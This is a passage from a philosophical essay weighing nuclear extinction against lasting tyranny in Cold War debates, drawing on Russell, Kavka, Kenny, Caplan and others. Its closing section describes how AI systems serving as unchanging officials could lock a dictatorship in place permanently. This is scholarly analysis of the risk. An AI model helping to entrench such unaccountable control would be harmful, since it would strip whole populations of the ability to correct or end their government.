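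Even if a regime did crush every independent mind, the argument may show only that life under tyranny lacks most of what is good about a free life, which would put t close to 0. Extinction is better only if t is below 0, meaning that life under tyranny is worse than no life at all. Constant fear or torture could make it that bad, but the loss of freedom alone does not obviously do so. If the tyranny might end, the later years of freedom also count in favour of survival.

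That leaves Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady, as the best-known person said to have preferred extinction outright. The occasion was an episode of *Prospects of mankind with Eleanor Roosevelt* (1960), a discussion series made by the Boston television station WGBH. According to GBH, as the station is now called, she recorded it at the BBC's studios in London with Russell, the Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell, the peer Robert Boothby and Robert McKenzie of the London School of Economics. They discussed British defence and disarmament.

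In the passage reproduced on *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell says that he left thinking he must have misheard her, then read her remarks in the next morning's papers and had to accept that he had heard correctly. That makes a simple mishearing less likely. But he did not quote her or the papers, and his book came out in 1969, about nine years later. The archive entries that describe the programme do not quote her either, so the sources here contain only Russell's paraphrase of what she said. A 59-minute recording survives and could settle the question.

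The other records confirm only that the discussion happened. Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 126357* (2015) lists a note by Russell that dates the BBC session to 12 September 1960, and its *Record Detail for 79712* (2011) lists a letter of 22 September in which Roosevelt thanked him for taking part. GBH's date, 06/02/1960, does not fit either record.

Roosevelt's own writing is in some tension with the remark Russell reported. In *Negotiate with Russia Never Use the H Bomb*, she called the hydrogen bomb something that "no nation could ever use", because killing hundreds of thousands of innocent people would revolt the human conscience. She wanted to keep other modern weapons for local wars. This does not strictly contradict the remark, since a person can think one outcome worse than another and still refuse to do what would avoid it. But Russell's paraphrase is too little evidence to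 treat her as an advocate of nuclear war.

### From one's own death to everyone's

Many people admire someone who would die rather than submit, and the slogan "better dead than red" appeals partly for that reason. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that thermonuclear weapons had made the old appeal to liberty or death implausible. *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, an editorial in Worldview, reports her view that individuals can decide to die rather than lose their own liberty, but nobody can decide that for all of humanity. Arendt wrote *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, so she can hardly have said this because she thought totalitarian rule was mild.

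Her objection is sound as far as it goes. A person who volunteers to die can give up only their own claim to life. One could reply that a life without freedom is not worth living for anybody, so other people lose nothing of value by dying, but many of them would disagree. Hook had particular reason to listen to them, because he defined what the West was defending as people's freedom to choose their own way of life and "to be different", and preferring life under Communism to the risk of death is a choice about how to live.

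Another way is to appeal to democracy. Citizens who lose an election still have to accept the result, and a democratic government may send them to war. This might justify risking the lives of its own adults, but not the lives of people in neutral countries or of Soviet citizens, who had no meaningful vote in either bloc's elections. The essay *I'd Rather Be…* goes further and suggests that both sides may already have chosen for the whole world by building and stockpiling the bombs. They do seem to have chosen the risk for everyone, if not the result. Hook's policy of readiness exposed everyone to some chance of war, even if he was correct that it made war less likely.

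The best answer for people who put freedom first is that submission is also imposed on those who never agreed to it, in the West as well as in neutral countries. Russell once feared that after a Soviet invasion of Western Europe "practically the whole educated population" would go to labour camps in Siberia, as he wrote in a letter of May 1948 to Walter Marseille that Hayhurst quotes.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people would accept a 5 per cent risk of extinction to stay free, and the other 40 would not. Resisting would expose the 40 to a risk they reject, while submitting would put the 60 under a tyranny they would have risked their lives to avoid. Neither policy respects everyone's wishes, so a government cannot justify resisting or submitting by pointing to the people who oppose the alternative.

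The two impositions still differ in who carries them out. A government that launches its missiles kills people in neutral countries itself, at least through fallout, whereas one that surrenders leaves them exposed to oppression by someone else. Many people think it is worse to kill an innocent person than to fail to protect one, and for them, neutrals have a stronger objection to nuclear war than to surrender. Hook could reply that the aggressor who forced the war would be to blame for it, but it is not clear that another government's guilt entitles anyone to kill neutrals.

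Considering future generations may shift the balance back towards freedom. If a tyranny lasts for two hundred years, billions of people will be born into it without having had any say, whereas people who never exist have nothing imposed on them. Those born under the tyranny could fairly blame the generation that submitted. But they could not easily say that their ancestors should have let the species die out instead, unless their own lives were worse than never having lived. They could more reasonably wish that their ancestors had taken a small risk of extinction for a good chance of freedom, although they would not have been born if extinction had followed.

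## The case for rejecting the choice as posed

Many people refused to say whether they would rather be red or dead, and not only to dodge the question. Some thought a competent government could avoid both, and most of them wanted to keep nuclear weapons. Others objected that no policy guarantees either outcome, so the decision depends on probabilities that the slogans leave out. These people disagreed about whether to keep the weapons. Still others, many of them Catholics, thought it wrong to threaten millions of innocent people with death, whatever the threat might prevent, and wanted to give the weapons up.

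### Avoiding both outcomes

President John F. Kennedy made the best-known case for avoiding both extinction and tyranny. In his *Address at University of Washington* (1961), three months after the Berlin Wall went up, he discussed how hard it was for a world power to defend freedom and keep the peace. He said that Americans who wanted to give way and Americans who wanted to fight made the same mistake of thinking the country had to end up either red or dead. Kennedy, like Hook, expected a mixture of arms and negotiation to prevent both.

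The Cuban missile crisis, eleven months later, ended in neither nuclear war nor surrender. The Soviet Union took its missiles home, and its leaders lost face but kept their country and their system. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the British philosopher Anthony Kenny called the withdrawal a humiliating retreat and said the world should be grateful for it. Most confrontations allow a concession much smaller than surrender, although Hook's worry about blackmail applies to a government that makes too many.

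Some policies might also reduce the risk of war without making conquest more likely. *I'd Rather Be…* recommends a ban on nuclear tests because it would slow the arms race and make both sides less confident in a first strike, with almost no loss of security. The essay also blames the slogans for part of the danger. It argues that Americans armed without limit because they assumed the Soviet Union would only be aggressive, and that the Soviet Union responded likewise. If that is right, people who insisted on the choice were helping to bring it about. But the essay concedes that the assumption had some basis, since the Soviet Union had taken over Eastern Europe.

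One objection is that a choice can be false for years and then become real within hours. Kenny quotes Paul Bracken, whose 1983 study of nuclear command systems warned that putting forces on alert might itself provoke a war. Leaders who understood this might be too frightened to act, and European governments in particular would then have to decide whether to be "red or dead". They would have little time to look for a third option. Kenny put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at thirty minutes, and that of a Soviet cruise missile in Europe at about ten. In 1979 an operator's mistake at the American air defence headquarters produced a false report of a nuclear attack, and fighters took off from three bases before anyone found the error.

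Someone who shares Kennedy's view can reply that this is a reason to build better warning systems and keep fewer weapons on alert, not to choose a slogan. That is good advice for peacetime, but a nuclear-armed government also has to tell its forces what to do if everything else fails, and it cannot write those orders without deciding between retaliation and surrender. Even *I'd Rather Be…*, which rejects "bumper-sticker logic", chooses life under Communism if those really were the only two options, in the hope that the nation would become free again.

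### Choosing between risks

A contributor to the 1962 Partisan Review symposium wanted to stop using the slogans for a different reason, finding talk of dying on one's feet "terrifyingly inappropriate" to nuclear war. People who fought to the death in earlier wars at least faced an enemy who could see their courage, but courage has nothing to do with millions of people being obliterated in a few seconds. Yet the writer also thought that a person who calls nuclear war unjustifiable has said very little about politics, beyond ruling out a first strike.

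"Better red than dead" compares two outcomes, but the writer argued that as a policy it would probably mean accepting near-certain Communist domination of the world in return for a likely respite from nuclear war. The respite might last only a few decades, until the Communist powers fell out with each other. Even submission would not bring complete safety from nuclear weapons, so governments had to balance the risk of war against the risk of Communist expansion. The writer suspected that the arms race had already become so dangerous that the West could make war less likely only by making Communist expansion more likely. This conclusion is much less comfortable than Kennedy's because it rejects the slogans but accepts that the trade-off is real.

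Defenders of deterrence often made this trade-off with a short calculation. Kenny, who disagreed with them, gave a typical version. Suppose nuclear war is ten times as bad as Communist domination, but disarmament makes domination virtually certain while deterrence carries only a 1 per cent risk of war. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 with deterrence and 1 with disarmament.

In 1980 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described each superpower as choosing between deterrence, with a smaller risk of a graver disaster (nuclear war), and disarmament, with a greater risk of a lesser one (domination by its rival). He thought that neither of the usual rules for such decisions worked well. Maximising expected value requires reasonably reliable figures for how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be, and nobody has them. Under the other rule, maximin, people choose the option whose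 worst possible result is less bad. This needs no probabilities, but it ignores them even when they are obvious. If domination is the worst that disarmament could bring, a superpower following maximin would disarm even if domination were then certain and the chance of war under deterrence were one in a billion.

Kavka instead proposed a disaster avoidance principle, under which a person should choose the option least likely to lead to a disaster of either kind. He thought domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence, so the principle allowed a superpower to keep its deterrent.

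He meant the principle for a narrow class of decisions, in which the chooser has no reliable figures for the probabilities or the values but can say which disaster is more likely and which is worse. Both outcomes must be extremely bad and of roughly the same order of magnitude. The principle is fairly plausible under those conditions. Someone who has to cross a gorge by one of two bridges, and would probably die if either collapsed, has good reason to take the sturdier one even if the drop beneath it is longer.

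The principle can still conflict with expected value. In the earlier model, with r at 0.6 and t at 0.5, submitting to tyranny loses 0.2 relative to a free future, while extinction loses 1. Now suppose deterrence carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and disarmament carries a 20 per cent risk of tyranny but no risk of war:

Expected loss from deterrence: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

Expected loss from disarmament: 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04

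Kavka's principle favours deterrence, because it carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 20 per cent for disarmament. Expected value favours disarmament, because extinction is five times as bad as submission but only a quarter as likely. The two rules agree again if t is below 0.375, because tyranny is then bad enough for expected value to favour deterrence too.

The example does contain figures that real governments lack, as Kavka could reply, but his own conditions require some idea of how much worse one disaster is than the other. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he acknowledges that the fallout and dust from a retaliatory strike might wipe out humanity. If extinction would also prevent trillions of future lives, it could be thousands of times worse than a tyranny that ends after a century, and the two disasters would no longer be of the same order. In *Nuclear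 Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) compared the same two dangers and favoured American nuclear disarmament. Kavka's principle is therefore better suited to a war that most of humanity would survive than to one that would kill everyone. It might also apply to extinction if the alternative were a tyranny that never ended, since that would ruin the long future too.

The American philosopher Douglas Lackey thought a rough calculation was possible and that it favoured disarmament. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey, 1985) summarises his argument, which first appeared in a 1982 article, "Missiles and Morals". He compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, with the most likely attack on a United States that had given up its nuclear weapons, in which only one side fires. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people.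 Deterrence would therefore save lives only if war under it were less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack after disarmament. If the chance of an attack after disarmament were 10 per cent, the chance of war under deterrence would have to be below about 0.67 per cent. Lackey did not believe deterrence reduced the risk that much.

Kavka weighed war against domination, while Lackey weighed a larger slaughter against a smaller one and took lives as the main measure. If only lives matter, a tyranny that kills nobody is no loss, which in the model means setting t at 1. Lackey knew that many people worried about nuclear blackmail, and he said he had dealt with it in the original article. But comparing casualties cannot settle the matter for anyone who also cares about freedom. The argument from casualties even gets stronger as a country becomes more willing to submit, because an enemy who can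 get everything by threats has little reason to attack.

His argument also depends on a ratio of probabilities that nobody could measure, because one of them concerns an American disarmament that never happened.

Lackey offered another comparison that needs less precision. By 1985 scientists were warning of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Lackey supposed that this would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and that American drivers killed 20,000 people a year. At that rate, drivers would take 10,000 years to kill as many people as one nuclear winter. He asked whether anyone could believe that deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe. If not, deterrence exposed foreigners to a greater annual risk of death than American drivers imposed on everyone else. By his count, the countries practising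 deterrence held only a third of the world's population, so the other two thirds bore the risk without having chosen the policy.

Kenny had a more basic objection to all such calculations. A government that talks about the "risk of war" treats war as something that happens to it, when part of the risk is that the government itself will decide to fire. He compared this to a married man who says he wants to end an affair but keeps going to places where he will meet his lover. If the affair continued, his friends would doubt that he wanted to end it rather than blame bad luck.

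The comparison works for a single person but less well for a state. A prime minister cannot control what a successor will do with the weapons twenty years later and so, as Kenny admitted, has to treat that partly as a risk. But he thought citizens of a democracy share responsibility for what later governments do in their name. If he is right, they should ask what they would be willing to have those governments do, as well as what those governments are likely to do.

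### Acts that nothing can justify

The lawyer John Finnis, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and the theologian Germain Grisez thought this question decided the matter. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), they concluded that nuclear deterrence was unjustifiable. They appealed to what they called the "common morality" of the Jewish and Christian tradition. Bishop explained in *The Crime of Deterrence* (1988) that this morality holds some acts to be always wrong, whatever good they achieve or evil they avoid.

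They argue that deterrence is wrong even if nobody ever fires a missile. It is wrong to kill innocent people intentionally, and it is also wrong to intend to do something wrong. A state that practises deterrence intends to destroy enemy cities if the enemy attacks first, so it is already doing wrong in peacetime. Finnis explained in a 1988 article why the people in those cities count as innocent. In an exchange of cities, the purpose of the strike would not be to stop anyone fighting, so nobody it killed would die as a combatant, not even a soldier who happened to be there.

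Grisez had believed since 1970 that people who shared this intention should repent and help to dismantle the deterrent immediately. In *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, he repeated that no bad consequence, including anything the Soviet Union might do, could justify keeping it. He also rejected a popular compromise. Britain's Cardinal Basil Hume, for example, condemned any use of the weapons against civilians but tolerated deterrence as a temporary step towards disarmament. In *If the Present United States Nuclear Deterrent Is Evil* (1982), Grisez replied that if the deterrent was evil, a country could not keep it while waiting for the other side to disarm.

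This view can require a country to accept tyranny even if tyranny would be worse than extinction, because it limits what people may do to bring about an outcome and does not rank the outcomes themselves. Someone might believe that a Communist empire would last for ever and that life in it would be worse than no life at all. That person would still have to give up the deterrent if it depended on an intention to commit mass murder.

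It can also conflict with putting survival first. If destroying a city full of innocent people were the only way to prevent human extinction, someone who cared most about survival would probably do it, but Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's position would forbid it.

They also did not think the West should stop resisting. The New York Review of Books quotes their book's central dilemma: common morality "requires the West to oppose the Soviets" but excludes any intent to kill innocents. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* called the book a "conservative" defence of giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally. A country that did so could still use conventional forces, strikes or civil disobedience against an invader. But a critic in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance* complained that the three had called for strategic nuclear disarmament without examining which forces a country could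 still rightly use. The complaint is fair, because people who expect to live with the consequences of disarmament would want to know whether they could defend themselves at all.

Kenny reached a similar conclusion but also compared the outcomes. He granted that someone might sincerely prefer dying in a nuclear attack to living under Russian rule, but doubted that many people did. People in Warsaw already lived under the kind of regime the West feared, and he asked whether anyone thought they wanted the West to end their suffering with a nuclear bomb. This is a good reply to people who called Communist rule in the 1980s worse than death, but it shows less about a harsher regime with no free countries left.

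He even used a version of maximin. He thought nuclear devastation was so much worse than Russian domination that a country should avoid any policy that could lead to devastation, regardless of the probabilities. But he considered a principle he traced to Socrates more important, that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it. He thought this was true even when the two wrongs were equally bad, so his objection to deterrence did not depend on domination being better than war.

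### Limited strikes and bluffs

Some defenders of deterrence accepted the ban on killing innocents but thought they could respect it. One idea was to aim only at military bases, transport and command centres. Civilians would die, but not intentionally, and just war theory has long treated unintended deaths differently if they are proportionate to the aim. Kenny called this the most powerful moral defence of deterrence, but he cited a British government exercise that assumed a Soviet attack with no bombs on inner London. Hits on five targets around the edge of the city, such as Heathrow airport, would still have killed 5 million people in the London area within two months. He thought a comparable strike on the Warsaw Pact would probably kill tens of millions, and that it would be "reckless folly" to launch one against an enemy who could retaliate in full.

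Another idea was for a government to bluff by secretly deciding never to fire. It would then have no murderous intention, yet its enemies might still be afraid to attack. Kenny agreed that this could work in principle, because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. He also conceded that national leaders might have no settled intention either way. But a credible deterrent also needs crews in submarines and missile silos who will fire when ordered, so the crews could not all be told about the bluff. Kenny considered soldiering an honourable profession, and it horrified him that the policy made willingness to commit mass murder "a mark of the good serviceman".

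### Can it be right to intend a wrong?

Kavka rejected an earlier step in the argument. He accepted that retaliation could be wrong but denied that this made it wrong to intend to retaliate. In what he called a special deterrent situation, only a real intention to retaliate is likely to prevent a terrible and unjust attack, because the enemy would probably see through a bluff. The intention would very probably succeed, and the stakes are enormous and heavily favour having it. But if the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

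Suppose the intention cuts the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. A nation that forms it accepts a 1 per cent risk of committing a massacre to reduce its risk of suffering one by 19 percentage points. Kavka thought it would then be right to form the intention but wrong to carry it out. Most intentions matter only because they lead to the act, so it makes sense to judge them by the act. A deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does, and if it works, the nation never has occasion to carry it out.

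B. C. Butler, a Catholic bishop, gave a reply that Kenny found decisive. He argued that nobody can intend to respond to a situation they are certain will never arise. If deterrence were certain to work, there would be no wrongful intention to excuse, but since it isn't certain, the intention is real and someone may have to act on it. This shows that the intention is a willingness to kill, which Kavka never denied, but not that a small risk of doing wrong is always worse than a large risk of letting a catastrophe happen.

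Kavka's own argument creates a bigger problem for him. He also concluded that a rational and morally good person could not form the intention to retaliate, even knowing that it would be right to form it. Such a person would see conclusive reasons against retaliating and could not sincerely plan to ignore them. A vengeful person could form the intention easily. So a good government that followed Kavka's advice would have to corrupt itself or hand the weapons to people willing to use them, which is what Kenny found so horrible about training the crews.

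*The Ethics of the Bomb*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, describes an argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it involves an intention to retaliate, retaliation would be murder, and it is wrong to intend a murder. It reports that few students want to accept this conclusion, but that denying any of the three premises raises its own difficulties. McMahan rejected the argument in *Deterrence and Deontology* but believed there were other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence.

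Kavka's objection matters most to people who think a rule can give way when enough lives are at stake. He pointed out that several philosophers who called moral rules absolute, including Robert Nozick and Michael Walzer, allowed for possible exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who allows such an exception has to say how large and how likely the catastrophe must be, which means estimating risks again. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez avoided this by allowing no exceptions, but they had to accept that a country that obeyed the rule might be conquered.

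## How bad tyranny would be and whether it would end

Anyone who weighs extinction against tyranny, instead of following an absolute rule, has to estimate how good life under the tyranny would be (t) and how likely the tyranny is to end (r). Cold War writers mostly guessed. Russell appealed to the general history of tyrants, and Hook to a few vivid cases such as the Moscow Trials. We now have better evidence about how long tyrannies last, because several of the regimes they argued about have since fallen or softened, but the value of life under one is still very hard to measure.

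### When a life is worse than none

Killing alone cannot make a tyranny worse than extinction, because extinction kills everyone. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the American economist Bryan Caplan puts the number of civilians killed by totalitarian governments in the twentieth century at over 100 million, including about 65 million in Maoist China, though historians dispute such totals. Even in Cambodia, where he thinks the death rate was highest, 75 per cent of the population was alive after three years of Khmer Rouge rule. If t is negative, the reason has to be what life is like for the people a regime does not kill, or what its victims suffer before they die.

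How bad their lives would have to be depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so they think a life is worse than none if the pain outweighs the pleasure. Someone who spent five years in a labour camp and fifty years in a small flat with a family they loved might still have had more pleasure than pain. Other philosophers think freedom, knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, so losing all three would bring the value of a life down towards zero even if it were painless.

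The two views lead to different judgments if a regime changes what people are like. *Calamity Theory*, a critical book about existential risk, quotes Arendt in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* as saying that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself" and that the concentration camps were laboratories for it. If a regime succeeded and bred contented subjects who never wanted to think for themselves, a hedonist might give that future a fairly high t, while someone who values freedom for its own sake would put it near 0.

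Caplan suggests that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". He supports this with a long passage from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which an official promises a world without love, art or curiosity, where people feel only fear, rage, triumph and self-abasement. Such a world would be worse than nothing on almost any account of well-being. But the passage is fiction, and even in the novel the official is describing a world the Party has yet to achieve. Under Stalin, people still fell in love and told jokes, though some were sent to the camps for joking.

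Caplan's own account of history gives a reason to doubt that a lasting tyranny would be that cruel. He argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to force people to change how they lived. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear. Rulers who wanted only to stay in power could therefore be much milder than Stalin. Their rule would be as bad as the tyranny Orwell described only if they wanted cruelty for its own sake, or thought they needed it to change how their subjects lived.

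### What people under tyranny report

The obvious way to estimate t is to ask people under repressive regimes how satisfied they are, but totalitarian governments have rarely let independent researchers do this. Caplan writes that people in the free world were visibly richer and happier than those under totalitarian rule, and that many merely authoritarian governments provide reasonable levels of happiness, but he cites no surveys for either claim.

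East Germany may be the nearest thing to an exception. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, was first conducted there in June 1990, and people rated their satisfaction with life at an average of between 6 and 7 out of 10. People who wished they had never been born would not rate their lives that highly. But the dictatorship had collapsed the previous autumn, so the ratings don't show how people felt while it ruled them.

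Surveys taken under a dictatorship would have worse problems. People who suspect that the police will read their answers have good reason to overstate how happy they are. The surveys would also miss the people the regime had treated worst, since the dead cannot answer and nobody would be allowed to interview prisoners. Suppose a free life is worth 1, 95 per cent of a population have lives worth 0.2, and the other 5 per cent are in camps, where life is worth −2. A survey of only those outside the camps would find an average of 0.2, even if everyone answered honestly. The true average is (0.95 × 0.2) − (0.05 × 2), which is 0.09. Interviewing exiles instead would bias the result the other way, because the people who hated the regime most were more likely to leave.

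Even an unbiased survey would not show how low a rating must be before life is worse than not existing. Someone who rates their life at 2 out of 10 might still be very glad to be alive.

People's behaviour gives a little evidence of how bad tyranny is. Roughly 3 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall closed the last easy route in 1961. Many of them clearly preferred freedom to tyranny, but that implies only that t was below 1 for them. Most people who could not leave went on living and had children, which is some evidence that they did not think life there was worse than no life. This is not conclusive, because people also stay alive out of fear of death, for the sake of their families, or because they expect the regime to fall. That last reason would disappear under a tyranny everyone knew to be permanent.

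A better test would be to ask people who lived under a totalitarian regime, once they can speak freely, whether they would rather have skipped those years, as if under anaesthetic. If most former prisoners said yes and most other citizens said no, that would locate 0 much more precisely than a satisfaction score does. The test would still leave out the dead, and survivors may remember those years as better than they felt at the time because they now know they survived.

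### Giving priority to suffering

Some people would reject the calculation that gave an average of 0.09, because it lets the modest lives of the majority make up for the suffering in the camps. The suffering-focused view holds that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. A moderate version gives suffering extra weight. If each unit of suffering counts three times, the same society has a value of 0.19 − 0.30, or −0.11. If a free future contained hardly any suffering of this kind, t would then be about −0.11, and a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction.

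In the strictest version, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that governments should try to reduce suffering rather than maximise happiness. R. N. Smart, another philosopher, replied in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about suffering, and who had a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, would have a duty to use it.

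Smart meant this as a reason to reject the principle, and most people would agree with him. The strict version is also a poor defence of the freedom-first view, because some people would suffer terribly in a free future too, from disease, accidents or crime. It therefore implies that extinction would be better than either future. The simple model cannot represent this position, because it assumes that a free future is better than extinction.

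The moderate version is much more plausible, and what it implies depends partly on how many people a tyranny would torture or imprison, for how long, and whether it would keep finding new victims. The victims might not all be human. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns of a "digital totalitarianism" in which an oppressive state refuses to protect AI systems that deserve moral consideration and uses them in ways that make them suffer. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, but a state could run far more of them than it has citizens, so if they can, t could be much lower than human experience suggests.

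Better evidence about prisons or the minds of AI systems could settle how much suffering there would be, but not how many modestly happy lives make up for one spent in a camp. Two people could agree on every fact about the society in the example and still disagree about whether t is 0.09 or −0.11.

### How past tyrannies ended

Caplan asks whether the great totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. He thinks luck largely explains why Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan sees every reason to think Hitler would have ruled for life if he had followed their advice.

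In the Soviet Union and China, the change came after Stalin and Mao died without arranging for equally committed successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who later removed him suppressed public discussion of the Party's past but did not bring back mass murder. As the leadership aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find, and in 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev became leader at 54. His moderate reforms escalated, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won the power struggle after Mao's death in 1976, then privatised farming in all but name and let people live relatively normal lives. China remained a dictatorship, but according to Caplan it was no longer totalitarian.

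Caplan argues that the systems Stalin and Mao led changed because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them. He rejects the common view that the systems changed because they did not work, pointing out that Stalin and Mao were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the most important reason the new leaders were unwilling was that they could see free countries doing better. Senior officials were especially likely to see those countries for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system.

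A regime could avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But totalitarian economies improve slowly, so a country that also refuses foreign ideas will fall behind its neighbours, until they can remove its government at little risk to themselves. Caplan had already written in a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib that a totalitarian state has to either expose its future leaders to demoralising influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals.

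This history supports Russell's belief that tyrannies end, but also Hook's view that free countries help to end them.

North Korea is the hardest case for Caplan's account. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, even though neighboring South Korea is now vastly richer. Its nuclear weapons also make it risky for anyone to overthrow. So isolation may work for longer than he expected if a regime can deter invasion and keeps the succession in the family. But Albania, which was also isolated, gave up Communism soon after the rest of Eastern Europe.

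Caplan admits that there are very few cases to learn from, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as one case. Political scientists could get more evidence by looking at every change of leader in modern autocracies. If successors who had studied or travelled in free countries liberalised more often than other successors, that would support his explanation. If both groups liberalised equally often, a world state might be less stable than he fears.

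### If there were no free countries left

Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. Its leaders would have no better society to compare theirs with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". A few totalitarian states could be almost as stable if they divided the world between them, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But the more states there were, the greater the chance that one would liberalise and make the rest look bad.

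The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, raises the related objection that people harmed by any world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by leaving. The 3 million people who left East Germany would have had nowhere to go under one.

A world state would have no outside rivals, but it could still have internal ones. A regional governor with an army might break away, or two factions might fight over the succession. Caplan mentions secession as a danger to a world of several tyrannies, and it would also threaten a single world tyranny.

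Caplan thinks better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because ordinary dissidents were already under control and the real threat comes from secret doubters inside the party. He is more worried about brain scans that could expose those doubters, drugs that make people docile, and genetic screening that keeps independent-minded citizens out of the party or prevents their birth. Technology could also remove another check on totalitarian rule, the death of the leader. If medicine could stop ageing, a dictator might never need a successor. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if their doctors could have kept them in peak condition.

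Screening successors could make a tyranny last much longer. As a rough calculation, suppose each leader rules for 25 years, so a thousand years includes 40 successions, and each succession has a 20 per cent chance of producing a reformer who ends the tyranny. The chance that the tyranny lasts a thousand years is then 0.8 to the power of 40, or about 0.013 per cent. If screening cuts the chance of a reformer to 1 per cent, the chance of lasting a thousand years rises to 67 per cent, but the chance of lasting ten thousand years is still below 2 per cent. To be permanent, a tyranny would need to reduce the risk at each succession almost to zero, or stop having successions.

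Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years, and then lasts a thousand years or more, at 5 per cent. He also says how that figure would change if he learned more:

| If this happened | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents control it | 3% |
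| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He calls these guesses, and the exact figures deserve little weight. But they show that he thinks the number of countries matters most, since going from many to one raises the probability 250 times. They also imply that he put the chance of a single world state at no more than 20 per cent, because 25 per cent of anything higher would exceed his overall estimate of 5 per cent.

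This conflicts with Bostrom's argument for stronger global governance. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action. But he thinks people have usually exaggerated such dangers, and he warned on Econlib (2008) that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat.

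Whether tyranny is the greater threat depends heavily on how long it would last. Suppose a world government raises the chance of a permanent tyranny from 0.1 to 25 per cent. With t at 0.5, the government would have to remove an extinction risk of about 12.5 per cent to be worth having. But Caplan's estimate covers any tyranny that lasts at least a thousand years. If the tyranny lasted only a thousand years of a million-year future, removing an extinction risk of about 0.0125 per cent would be enough.

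Tyranny might also make extinction more likely. Caplan describes how fear stops people in totalitarian states from reporting bad news, and how Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such a government could miss the signs of an accident or a new disease until it was too late. But it might do better than a democracy against a danger it recognised. Stalin made the atomic bomb his top priority and got one remarkably fast.

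Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. Knowing how often large federations have turned into dictatorships, and whether particular constitutional safeguards made this less likely, would help in judging between the two views. But no federation has covered the whole world, so none of these cases would show the effect of having no outside rivals.

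### Dystopia and lock-in through AI

Totalitarian rule is only one way the future could go permanently wrong. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a world where civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". By that definition t is close to 0 or below it, so a permanent tyranny in which most people lived fairly good lives might not qualify as one.

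Ord divides these dystopias by who wants them, according to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. Competition could produce one if, to avoid losing to the others, every country or company had to adopt practices that all of them hated. An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and arguably in North Korea. A desired dystopia is one that most people want even though it has lost most of what is valuable.

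People in a desired dystopia would say in a survey that they were very satisfied with their lives. Caplan mentions a similar possibility from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which drugs or genetic engineering make people want to do what the government asks, so the government no longer needs much violence. This kind of tyranny might be the least unpleasant to live under and also the hardest to end, because nobody would want to end it. Someone who thinks t depends only on how people feel should worry about this kind of tyranny much less than someone who values freedom for its own sake.

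Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how AI might make a regime permanent in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions, or plausibly trillions, of years.

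Human officials reinterpret their orders, lose faith in the regime and die. A regime that uses AI systems as officials can store exact copies in many places, keep comparing the system in use with the original, and correct any drift. The dictator's death would then no longer create a succession problem, because the AI systems would keep carrying out the dictator's wishes and would never be replaced by people with different ideas.

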